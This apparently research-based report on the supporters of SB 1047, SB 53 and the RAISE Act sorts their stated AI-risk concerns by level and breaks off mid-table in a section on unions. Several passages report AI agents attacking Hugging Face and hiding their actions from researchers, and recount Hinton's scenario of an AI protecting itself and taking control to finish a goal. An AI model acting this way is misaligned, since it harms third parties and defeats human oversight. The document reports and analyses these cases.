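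Earlier lists for SB 53 show when supporters joined. In spring 2025, when the bill covered only whistleblowers and CalCompute, the Senate Judiciary Committee listed 16 supporters, eight of them AI safety groups, and no opponents. By 16 July, after Wiener had added the disclosure rules, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed 38 organisations (40 entries, counting Encode once), 12 of them AI safety groups. Sixteen more organisations joined by September. Nine worked on children, families or youth, and only one, the Future of Life Institute, was an AI safety group.

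| SB 53 list | Organisations | AI safety groups | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| July 2025 | 38 | 12 | 32% |
| September 2025 | 54 | 13 | 24% |

This is roughly what one would expect if a small movement started a bill and others then supported it for their own reasons.

Some of the new supporters may have endorsed a stronger bill than the one that passed. The September analysis warned that some organisations might not have had time to update their positions, because the amendments that dropped the independent audits had been published only the week before.

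### Who is missing from the SB 1047 list

The June 2024 list dates from the middle of the campaign. The Senate Judiciary Committee had published a list of 41 supporters in April. Five of them were not on the June list: the Iron Workers, the Future of Life Institute, the Foresight Institute, ForHumanity and the AI company Imbue. SEIU California, Chapman University and the Latino Community Foundation had been added.

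Neither committee explained the changes. The Future of Life Institute had wanted a stricter bill, and in April it asked Wiener to remove the $500 million damage threshold for cyberattacks and autonomous crime. It is unclear whether that is why it left the list. The Iron Workers backed SB 53 a year later, so their absence doesn't show that they had changed their minds about AI safety.

The bill also kept changing after June. Wiener amended it in mid-August, after what Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* described as productive conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers. The California Legislature passed the final text on 28 and 29 August, ten weeks after the June list. Some of the best-known supporters came forward around then or later. For example, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women urged Newsom to sign the bill in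 September, when no committee hearings remained where they could register support.

An official analysis prepared for the August floor votes would be a better guide to the final coalition, though it would still miss the September letters. Organisations that joined late could change the shares noticeably. If ten organisations from outside AI safety had joined after June and none had left, the AI safety share in the main sorting would have fallen from 33 to 27 per cent.

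### What one entry is worth

Each organisation counts once, whether it is a union with hundreds of thousands of members or a project run by two people, so SEIU California has the same weight as AI Lab Watch. Weighting by membership would make the AI safety groups count for almost nothing, but that would also be misleading, because most union members probably never heard of these bills.

Some entries are also not very independent of each other. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supports the student groups at Harvard and MIT, and all three appear separately on the SB 1047 list. They make up almost a quarter of the AI safety groups on that list.

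A bigger difficulty is that an organisation's mission isn't the same as its members' beliefs. A researcher at Redwood may think extinction is possible but unlikely, and someone at a parents' group may think it is probable. Sorting organisations by what they work on gives only indirect evidence of what their people expect to happen.

Supporters could also want different parts of the same bill. SB 53 required the state to try to place the CalCompute computing cluster within the University of California, which gave the university an obvious interest in the bill. The bill also reserved three of the 14 seats on the body planning the cluster for labor organisations. The university and the unions may also have cared about the safety rules, but the list doesn't show whether they did.

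### Backers of the RAISE Act

New York's legislature doesn't routinely publish staff analyses that list a bill's supporters, as California's does. Organisations there send memos of support to lawmakers and letters to the governor, whose office collects material on each bill in a file called a bill jacket. California's committee staff compared SB 53 with the RAISE Act in some detail in September 2025 but did not name the RAISE Act's supporters.

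A partial roster has to come from public campaigning:

- Encode campaigned for the RAISE Act.
- The president of the New York State Public Employees Federation, Wayne Spence, argued for it in the article he wrote with Bores.
- ParentsTogether Action and the Tech Oversight Project organised a letter in December 2025 in which parents asked Hochul to sign it.

This looks more like the coalition for SB 53 than the early one for SB 1047. ParentsTogether Action and Encode are also on the SB 53 list, as is Tech Oversight California. But campaigns tend to publicise their most appealing supporters, and four names are far too few to work out what share of the RAISE Act's backers were AI safety groups.

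## What risks did the academic supporters describe?

The official lists record organisations, so they leave out some of the bills' best-known supporters, who were individual professors. Four of them wrote to Governor Newsom and the leaders of California's legislature on 7 August 2024 to argue for SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a standard AI textbook. The fourth, Lawrence Lessig, is a Harvard law professor who founded Creative Commons, which provides free copyright licences.

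Hinton, Bengio and Russell had already signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which put them at level 3 on the concern scale. The letter they sent with Lessig describes the risks in much milder terms.

### The letter of August 2024

*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) warned that people could misuse AI to attack critical infrastructure, develop dangerous weapons or cause "other forms of catastrophic harm". These are level 1 risks, and roughly the harms in the bill. The professors added that the risks grow as companies build AI agents that can take significant actions without human direction, and as AI systems overtake people in more areas. That comes close to level 2, but the professors didn't write that people might be unable to stop such systems, and they didn't mention extinction.

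Most of the letter is about regulation, and someone who saw AI as just another dangerous product could have agreed with that part. The professors called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" because it required no licence and let companies assess their own risks. They pointed out that governments and industry had made aircraft and medicines remarkably safe, and complained that AI systems capable of catastrophe faced fewer rules than sandwich shops.

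Some investors had said that the bill rested on "science fiction scenarios". The professors replied that the risks were "probable and significant enough" to justify safety testing and common-sense precautions. Risks can meet that standard even if disaster is unlikely, just as people buy smoke alarms though few of them expect their house to burn down.

They also argued that if the risks really were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This is a good response to complaints about the bill's penalties for causing harm, because a company that is sure its model will never cause mass casualties has little reason to fear those penalties. The argument is weaker for the rest of the bill, since safety protocols and outside audits cost money whether or not the danger is real.

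The professors acknowledged that the "exact nature and timing" of the risks were uncertain, but they saw a real possibility that some would emerge within years. They predicted that gutting the bill would look like an even worse mistake within a year, once more capable models came out. Ten months later, the experts Newsom had convened reported that evidence had grown that AI could help novices with weapons of mass destruction, as had the evidence for concerns about loss of control. *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes the passage.

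In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents mounted a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, cites Hinton's observation that the agents also conspired to hide their actions from human researchers. Ma reports no deaths and no damage close to what SB 1047 was meant to prevent. But the criticism that these risks are science fiction is now harder to defend, at least for autonomous agents.

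### What Hinton says about extinction

Hinton also supported SB 1047 in a short statement of his own, which Senator Scott Wiener included in his response to the veto. He called the risks "very real" and asked for "legislation with real teeth", but named no particular harm, so the statement taken alone is level 0.

Later that year he told BBC Radio 4 that AI had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of wiping out humanity, according to Madhyamam's *AI could pose an existential threat*, which says he thought it could happen within 30 years. That estimate and his statement on the bill are at opposite ends of the concern scale.

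He has given roughly the same range since then, but not always for the same outcome. In April 2025 he told CBS that there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI systems would "take over", and called this a "wild guess", as Nolan (2025) reported in *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. This estimate concerns level 2, because a takeover needn't kill everyone.

In September 2026, on the BBC's Newsnight, Hinton broadly agreed with a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and who put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Hinton thought 10 per cent was not an unreasonable figure, though he said nobody knew how to estimate it properly, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技, 2026). He added that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away and now thought it might be ten years away or less. His estimate of the probability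 has therefore barely changed, but it now covers a shorter period, which makes the forecast much graver.

In his latest answer, he gave no number. When Channel 4 News asked him in November 2026 whether AI might really exterminate mankind, he said there was "a significant chance of that" but that people could still do a lot to prevent it (Kennedy, 2026, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*).

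Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent doesn't make him a doomer in the strict sense, because it means survival is much more likely. The best evidence that he is one is his 2024 remark that his own impression of the risk was above 50 per cent, and that he gave a lower figure out of respect for colleagues who were less worried. A critic could fairly give more weight to the higher figure.

Hinton doesn't put much weight on any of these probability estimates. He told CNN that people who make them are "just giving you their gut feeling", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). When Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that the 10 to 20 per cent figure had no basis in science, Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said that nobody would get on a bus if told it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing.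 Constantin (2026) reports the dispute in *'We're creating alien beings'*.

In an interview that Ma summarises, he gave a specific example of how disaster might come about. Someone tells an AI system to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might decide that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide for the sake of a better world to live in, and would drop that plan. But it might still protect itself so that it could finish the job, and it might take control away from people because control would help it do so. Nobody in this example intends any harm, unlike in the attacks on infrastructure described in the August 2024 letter.

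### Bengio and Russell

In July 2023 Bengio told the Australian broadcaster ABC that he put the probability of AI turning out "catastrophic" at around 20 per cent. That is close to Hinton's range, but catastrophe includes more outcomes than extinction. Both men's figures are well below what the strict definition of a doomer requires.

Bengio (2024) used much calmer language about SB 1047, calling it a "light touch and measured first step" in a Fortune opinion piece that August. He told TIME that companies would not solve the risks on their own while racing for market share and profit.

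By 2026 Bengio sounded much more alarmed. In September he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms, as RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) reports. This is a level 2 warning about something he described as already under way. It is stronger than the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which he chaired and which, according to Axios, found that the AI systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. He later warned of "huge dangers" in an interview with CBS News.

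Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* is about the danger of building machines that pursue fixed objectives better than people can. He argues that if the objective is slightly wrong, a capable enough machine will pursue it anyway and may resist correction. That is a level 2 fear. He also signed the extinction statement, which puts him at level 3, but neither his argument nor his signature shows how likely he thinks the worst outcome is.

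### Why the letter was so much milder

Someone who read only the letter would have guessed that these three men were worried about terrorists and hackers. Critics can fairly say that the professors' case to lawmakers left out the worst thing the three feared.

Their signatures on the extinction statement had been public for more than a year, though, and Fortune (2023) noted that Hinton's name was at the top of the list. The letter was also about a particular bill, which dealt with mass casualties and very large damage. Four people with different backgrounds had to agree on the wording, and they were writing to politicians who had been told that the whole subject was science fiction.

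The same four professors, including Hinton and Bengio, signed a letter supporting another California bill, SB 813, which would have set up independent bodies to certify AI systems. They praised a "pragmatic approach to AI governance" that would help to keep residents safe and keep California in the lead. They seem to have normally used mild wording in letters supporting bills, so these letters are a poor guide to what they feared.

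Hinton worried about ordinary risks as well as extreme ones. In October 2023, a few months after he signed the extinction statement, his biggest immediate worry was that AI would put a whole class of people out of work, according to Fortune.

### Lessig's reasons

Lessig, who is not a computer scientist, gave legal and institutional reasons for supporting SB 1047. He told TIME that the bill would meet an "urgent need" and that California was the best place to start because so many leading AI companies are there. He didn't say what would happen without the bill, so that comment is level 0. By signing the joint letter, however, he also endorsed its level 1 warning.

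Two parts of the letter fit his interests especially well. One is about why a state should act. Congress was deadlocked, and the Supreme Court had just ended *Chevron* deference, the rule that courts should usually accept a federal agency's reading of an unclear law. The professors argued that weaker federal agencies made state laws indispensable.

The other part strongly endorses the bill's protection for whistleblowers. Lessig had been representing, pro bono, current and former OpenAI employees who wanted the right to speak publicly about risks. A lawyer could want that protection for employees in any powerful industry, and the word "doomer" fits Lessig less well than it fits the letter's other three authors.

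### The other academics

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, its sponsors said more than 70 academic researchers had supported it (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). The only academics the sponsors named there were Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Lessig.

At least three of the four named academics had signed the extinction statement. These four are not a reliable guide to how many of the others signed, because sponsors name their most famous supporters and the statement's organisers also looked for well-known names.

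A group of academics that included Lessig, probably much the same group, had endorsed the bill in early September. They conceded that it did not address every risk but called it a "solid step forward", according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The risks it did not address could have been anything from biased algorithms to human extinction.

A year later, Wiener's office collected statements from academics who wanted Newsom to sign SB 53. In the strongest one, Russell said that researchers like himself and the leaders of major AI companies agreed that AI "could potentially cause catastrophes in the near future", which is a level 1 warning in his own name. He also repeated the 2024 letter's comparison with sandwich shops.

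Two colleagues were more restrained:

- Jessica Newman directs the AI Security Initiative at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, and spoke in a personal capacity. She said that the bill would produce public information that helps to reveal "signs of threats".
- Clark Barrett co-directs the Stanford Center for AI Safety. He called the bill a positive step towards a balance between "progress and prudence".

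Neither of them named a catastrophe, so both statements are level 0.

Hinton and Bengio also backed New York's RAISE Act in 2025. Their views on the risk were already well known, so their support adds no new evidence about academic opinion.

### How typical were they of AI researchers?

In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or journals. It received 2,778 responses, from about 15 per cent of those it contacted. The survey is a better guide to the field's views than the opinions of Hinton and Bengio, which people often treat as those of the whole field because the two are so famous.

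AI Impacts asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent. It asked others for the probability that human inability to control future AI would cause such an outcome, and their median answer was 10 per cent.

The two results seem inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Different people answered the two questions, but the gap probably has more to do with the wording, since the question about losing control brought a particular danger to mind. This suggests that the answers are rough impressions, as Hinton says his own are.

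Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent is higher than the typical researcher's in the survey, but a large minority were about as worried as he is. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Dan Hendrycks's 2023 figure of over 80 per cent is much further from the median than Hinton's.

The survey's low response rate is a serious weakness, because researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. The survey is also three years old, and its respondents had not seen the models of 2025 and 2026 or AI agents attacking a real company, so a new survey might well find higher numbers.

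In its response to the veto of SB 1047, Wiener's office said that 70 per cent of AI researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority, and that 73 per cent had "substantial" or "extreme" concern about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. Both figures match the AI Impacts survey. His office didn't mention the survey's more frightening answers about extinction. The finding about dangerous groups was more relevant to the bill and harder to dismiss as science fiction.

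Some prominent academics opposed SB 1047. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, then worked at Meta and taught at New York University. He disagreed with both about the danger, and Axios quotes him as saying that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Andrew Ng made a similar complaint about "hypothetical risks".

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford argued in Fortune that SB 1047 would hurt universities, small companies and developers who build on openly available models. Bengio wrote his own Fortune piece partly as a reply to her. TIME noted that her startup had taken money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill, but many professors without a startup might share her concern about academic research.

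Li then helped lead the expert group that Newsom set up after his veto, and so put her name to its finding that the evidence for loss-of-control concerns had grown. Although she had opposed a bill that Hinton and Bengio supported, she was evidently willing to take one of their main fears seriously.

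## What did AI company employees and executives who backed the bills believe?

In September 2024, while SB 1047 awaited Governor Newsom's decision, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a statement supporting it. Geoffrey Hinton, who had already backed the bill, signed as a former Google employee. Some of the signers took a position contrary to their employer's.

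### The employees' statement of September 2024

The signers warned that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to obtain biological weapons or hack into essential infrastructure, Axios reported on 9 September. They thought companies could test for these dangers and adopt reasonable safeguards. This is a level 1 warning, and they gave it as their own view. They didn't mention loss of control or extinction.

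Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reports 113 signers. It cites the San Francisco Standard's finding that 37 of them, about a third, worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The rest included former employees of those companies, anonymous signers, and employees of companies that had not opposed the bill. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Rob Keele, the head of legal at xAI, both signed. Neither outlet reports how many signers were anonymous or had already left, so it is unclear how many could have lost a job for signing.

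Thirty-seven people are a tiny part of these workforces. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each employed well over a thousand people in 2024, so the known signers at each company made up at most 1 or 2 per cent of its staff.

The signatories also selected themselves, unlike people chosen at random for a survey. The people who care most about a subject are the most likely to sign an open letter about it, so their views may be far from typical. But employees who shared the concern had good reasons to stay quiet. OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticise the company if they wanted to keep their vested equity, and it relented only after a public outcry. So the statement sets a minimum for how many employees wanted the bill, but is almost useless for estimating what the average employee thought.

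The statement is better evidence of what the individual signers believed. Someone at OpenAI who publicly backed a bill that OpenAI opposed had little to gain by it, and probably believed what they signed.

### Kokotajlo and Saunders

Two of the signers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, had already written to Newsom and legislative leaders on 22 August. Both had resigned from OpenAI, and they explained in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) that they had lost trust in the company to develop AI "safely, honestly, and responsibly".

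Most of their letter is about that loss of trust. They wrote that GPT-4 had gone into use in India in violation of OpenAI's own safety procedures, that the company had suffered a major security breach, and that it had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. In their view, none of this had caused a catastrophe only because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system. They also pointed out that OpenAI had already voluntarily committed to most of what SB 1047 would require. Someone with no strong views about AI could find this argument persuasive, since it is mainly about whether a company keeps its word.

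They themselves warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons, which puts the letter at level 1. For anything worse, they cited 25 scientists who had written in the journal Science about "extreme risks", and quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the worst case was "lights out for all of us". Altman's warning is at level 3, and quoting it was effective because his company was lobbying against the bill.

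Kokotajlo's fears went much further than the letter. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that he believes advanced AI could contribute to human extinction. In June 2024 he told the New York Times there was a 70 per cent chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. Unless he mostly meant catastrophes short of extinction, that makes him a doomer in the strict sense, like Dan Hendrycks.

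Saunders is harder to place. Both men signed the employees' open letter on extinction that the Assembly committee quoted in its analysis of SB 1047. Signing it puts Saunders at level 3 as well, but the letter included no probability.

### Anthropic's position on each bill

Among the large AI developers, Anthropic came closest to backing SB 1047. It initially did not support the bill. In a letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) offered its support only if the legislature made a long list of changes.

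Anthropic described two kinds of catastrophic risk. One was large-scale misuse (level 1), for example in cyberattacks or the production of bioweapons. The other was "the potential for AI systems to act autonomously in destructive ways", which is close to level 2, although Anthropic didn't write that people would be unable to stop such systems. It thought most existing models could not yet do this kind of harm, but models in the near future probably could.

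Anthropic objected to how the July draft would enforce safety, which was to let the state sue a company over an inadequate safety plan before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic wanted companies to write and publish their own plans, and to share liability if a catastrophe happened and a poor plan had contributed to it. It argued that developers have a duty to look into catastrophic uses of their models because they can train a model to refuse to help. By contrast, a court wouldn't blame a laptop manufacturer if a terrorist used one of its laptops to plan an attack, because the manufacturer couldn't have prevented it. Anthropic added that its approach should appeal to honest sceptics, who could ignore risks they didn't believe in but might be liable if they were wrong.

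Wiener adopted many of these changes. On 21 August, in a letter signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added, "However, we are not certain of this". Anthropic expected that serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years, and considered catastrophic risks both the most serious that AI raised and the least likely for the market to solve. It still worried about mandatory audits and about the attorney general's power to act before any harm had occurred. The letter included no request that Newsom sign the bill. After the veto, the bill's sponsors fairly described Anthropic as believing that the bill was "good on balance".

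Anthropic was much more favorable to SB 53 than to SB 1047, and endorsed it outright on 8 September 2025 (Anthropic 2025). It praised the bill for relying on disclosure and avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It mentioned only the catastrophes named in the bill, so the endorsement is level 1.

SB 53 closely resembles what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024. It requires companies to write and publish their own safety plans and penalizes them for not following them. Its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is also what Anthropic had requested in place of SB 1047's 72 hours. The main part of Anthropic's request that it leaves out is the rule on liability after a catastrophe. Anthropic probably moved from lukewarm approval of SB 1047 to full endorsement of SB 53 because the new bill was closer to what it wanted, which would explain the change even if its leaders had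 not become more frightened.

Anthropic took a similar position on the RAISE Act. After New York's legislature passed the first version in June 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark complained that key definitions were too broad and that 72 hours was too little time to report incidents. He also thought that multimillion-dollar fines for minor violations could threaten smaller companies. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, replied that it covered only companies spending more than $100 million on computing power, and that courts typically reserve maximum fines for severe violations. He added that Clark had hardly mentioned the threats to public safety that Anthropic usually called urgent.

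*New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both expressed support for the act by December, when Hochul signed it with a promise to bring it close to SB 53. Both companies also called for federal legislation. OpenAI had fought SB 1047 a year earlier, so a company's support for the milder laws is weak evidence of how worried its leaders were about AI risk.

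### What Amodei, Musk and Buterin expected

Nine days after Anthropic endorsed SB 53, an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom). He said he hated the term but put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, as Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports.

That phrase can cover a lot besides extinction. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* reports that in a January 2026 essay, Amodei described AI systems seizing power, autocratic states using AI for repression and individuals making bioweapons. Only the first is a loss of control. He also warned against "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about the risks. He belongs at level 3 because he signed the 2023 extinction statement, but he put the chance of disaster, broadly defined, at one in four, so he did not think it likely.

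Elon Musk, who founded xAI, came out for SB 1047 in late August 2024 (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*). He called it a tough decision and said that governments should regulate AI as they do any other product that might endanger the public. That statement alone is level 0. But according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he has put the risk that AI could destroy the world as high as 20 per cent, which is a level 3 fear.

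The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action also listed Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, among those who had praised SB 1047. In 2023 he put his p(doom) at around 10 per cent. Like Amodei and Musk, he took the possibility of disaster very seriously but thought humanity would more likely avoid it.

### Do large AI companies gain from regulation?

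Some critics think executives ask for regulation out of self-interest. Large companies can afford lawyers and safety teams more easily than small ones, so rules may protect them from new competitors, and talk of catastrophe helps win support for the rules. An executive with this motive isn't a doomer, because he doesn't believe his own warnings. Critics can call some supporters doomers and others self-interested, but the two explanations don't fit together well for the same person.

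Anthropic's reasons for endorsing SB 53 give this theory some support. The company wrote that the bill would formalise practices it already followed, so complying would require little change. It also wanted its competitors to follow the same rules, because companies might otherwise feel pressure to cut back on safety to compete. Amodei could sincerely believe these reasons and also expect the law to be good for Anthropic's business.

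Most of the large companies tried to stop SB 1047, which is the best evidence against the idea that they expected it to shut out their competitors. Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, and Meta told him that the bill could make California a worse place to develop AI. OpenAI complained of legal uncertainty and wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead. Reuters reported these objections in an article carried by ThePrint. SB 1047's cost threshold would also have spared most startups.

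This reply isn't conclusive for Anthropic, which might have gained from rules that its larger rivals disliked. It is more convincing for the 37 employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. If they were thinking of their employers' profits, we would expect them to have opposed the bill too.

The accusation came back in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reports that he put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, and some people took his post for fear marketing, while others thought it was a communications blunder. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) counters that influential figures in AI, including Hinton, had given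 similar warnings for years. Anthropic's July 2024 letter also shows that the company was writing about catastrophic risk more than two years before the planned share sale.

### The July 2026 statement

Hubinger had also signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a much larger employee statement, that summer. It appeared on 28 July, soon after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The statement warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" that AI would then improve "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". This is level 2, one level above the employees' statement of 2024.

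The AI workers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Some experts suggest an agreement like those on nuclear arms, in which each side accepts limits and can check on the other, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

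The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signers on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. By early August the total was 1,324, according to the software developer and blogger Willison.

On the first evening, Andrew Trask compared the number of signers from each company with the number of employees it had on LinkedIn. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reproduces Trask's figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

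| Employer | Share who signed | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

These shares are rough, because LinkedIn profiles are an imperfect count of staff and people kept signing for days. They also cover all staff, from chief scientists to recruiters, and Mowshowitz notes that far more than 4 per cent of the best-known people signed. So serious concern about losing control of AI is common among the people who run research at these companies, and at least a few hundred less prominent colleagues share it.

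The 2026 statement had 350 signers from OpenAI, compared with the 15 who backed SB 1047 in 2024. Worry about AI may well have grown, but OpenAI had also hired thousands of people, and signing had become much safer. In 2024 an OpenAI employee who signed was defying the company. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and the day after it appeared Altman said that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The later list therefore probably includes more people with mild concerns, and perhaps some who signed because their bosses had.

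The wording also made the statement easy to sign. Mowshowitz, who thinks AI could well kill everyone, admired the organisers for not spelling out the full danger, because this let people sign without accepting "a particular view of the risks we face". Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is far more pessimistic than most AI researchers, thought the statement still understated the danger. Kokotajlo saw it as good news and became more hopeful that people would make wise choices about AI.

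Seventy signers added public comments, and about five of these refer to human survival or existential risk. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." An anonymous Google employee wanted a world in which their children are not "wiped out", even if the risk of that is very low. Several others feared losing control of AI. Michael Tontchev, who works on safety testing at Meta, wrote that "you will just lose" to a superintelligence, as you would if you played chess against one.

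Most of the comments are milder. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were most likely, but that the risk of catastrophe was high enough to take seriously. Danny Sawyer of Google worried that a badly planned slowdown could do more harm than good, and signed because he wanted it planned properly. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* concludes from comments like these that the signers don't really agree. The list also includes Jacob Coxon, who has since left Anthropic and claims that AI could kill everyone by 2030 (Forlini, 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*).

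Encode, a sponsor of both California bills, helped to organise this statement. On 3 September 2026, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They called the recent behaviour of AI agents "a warning shot to us all", and worried about what would happen if researchers could not reliably stop models from "going rogue". That is closer to level 2 than most of what Wiener and Bores had said during their campaigns.

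But the employees' statement of 2026 doesn't mention any of the three bills, and its signers wanted the federal government to act, not California or New York. They were also reacting to events that had not yet happened in 2024 or 2025. Some of them had opposed one or more of the bills. Dean Ball, who signed as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, was one of SB 1047's most persistent critics in 2024.

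## Were unions and Hollywood performers worried about catastrophe or about work?

Unions and actors had reasons to want rules on AI besides fear of a catastrophe. Delivery drivers complained that software had fired them, and actors complained that strangers had copied their faces. Yet several unions and well over a hundred performers backed SB 1047, which would have done almost nothing about either problem. Some of these supporters may have shared the fear of cyberattacks and biological weapons behind the bill. Others may have wanted to help their political allies or to see the state stand up to the big technology companies.

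### Four unions that gave no reasons

The Iron Workers' California district council was the only union on the California Senate Judiciary Committee's list of SB 1047 supporters in spring 2024. SEIU California, part of a large union of service workers, had joined by June. After the veto, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action also counted the California Federation of Labor Unions and UFCW, which represents grocery and food workers, among the bill's supporters.

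Neither the committee nor the sponsors quoted any of these unions on why they supported the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists three union bodies as supporters, but the only argument in favour it prints is a long letter from Anthropic. For these four unions, the record on the bills is little more than names on lists, which isn't enough to place them on the concern scale.

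At least one journalist saw SEIU as a different kind of supporter from the AI safety groups. Johnson's short guide to SB 53 for the news site CalMatters, *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, listed SEIU separately from "several groups concerned that AI can go rogue and harm people". But he was summarising the coalition for general readers and did not investigate SEIU's motives.

SEIU had offered one possible reason in 2023, in a statement for the US Senate's forums on AI. Velazquez wrote for the union that liability "must be borne by those most profiting from these technologies", and that companies should not pass the costs on to workers and the public. SB 1047 is consistent with that view, because it would have let the state sue a developer whose model caused a disaster. A union could want that for the same reason it wants employers to pay for accidents at work. But SEIU also backed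 SB 53, which has no such rule, so liability can't be the whole explanation.

SB 53 also included a provision for public employees. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster, must include advice on how to prioritize the state's existing workforce. SEIU represents many of those workers.

The Iron Workers' reasons are the hardest to guess. Their members put up the steel in large buildings, including data centres, so a fast-growing AI industry means work for them. CalCompute might have created some work too, but one public cluster is small compared with what the companies were building. Perhaps someone in the union's leadership was worried about AI, or an ally asked for a favour.

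### SB 7 and the "robot bosses"

Unions gave their reasons at length when a bill was about work. On 3 October 2025, four days after Newsom signed SB 53, the California Federation of Labor Unions and 36 other organisations asked him to sign SB 7, which they called the No Robot Bosses Act. About 20 of the 37 were unions or union councils.

SB 7 would have regulated the software that employers use to manage workers. Employers would have had to tell workers before using it to make decisions about their jobs. If the software recommended disciplining or firing someone, a person would have had to review the decision and find other evidence for it. Workers could also have asked once a year to see the data the software had collected on them.

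The unions' letter describes Amazon delivery drivers who reported losing their jobs because of road works, traffic jams and locked apartment buildings. Nurses who find shifts through apps reported that the apps had cut them off for missing work when they were ill or their car had broken down. The letter also cites a survey in which 60 per cent of managers used generative AI for decisions about their staff, and 20 per cent let software make the final decision with no human involved.

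Newsom vetoed SB 7 later that month. The unions that backed the frontier AI bills did not all take part in this campaign:

| Union | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Letter for SB 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
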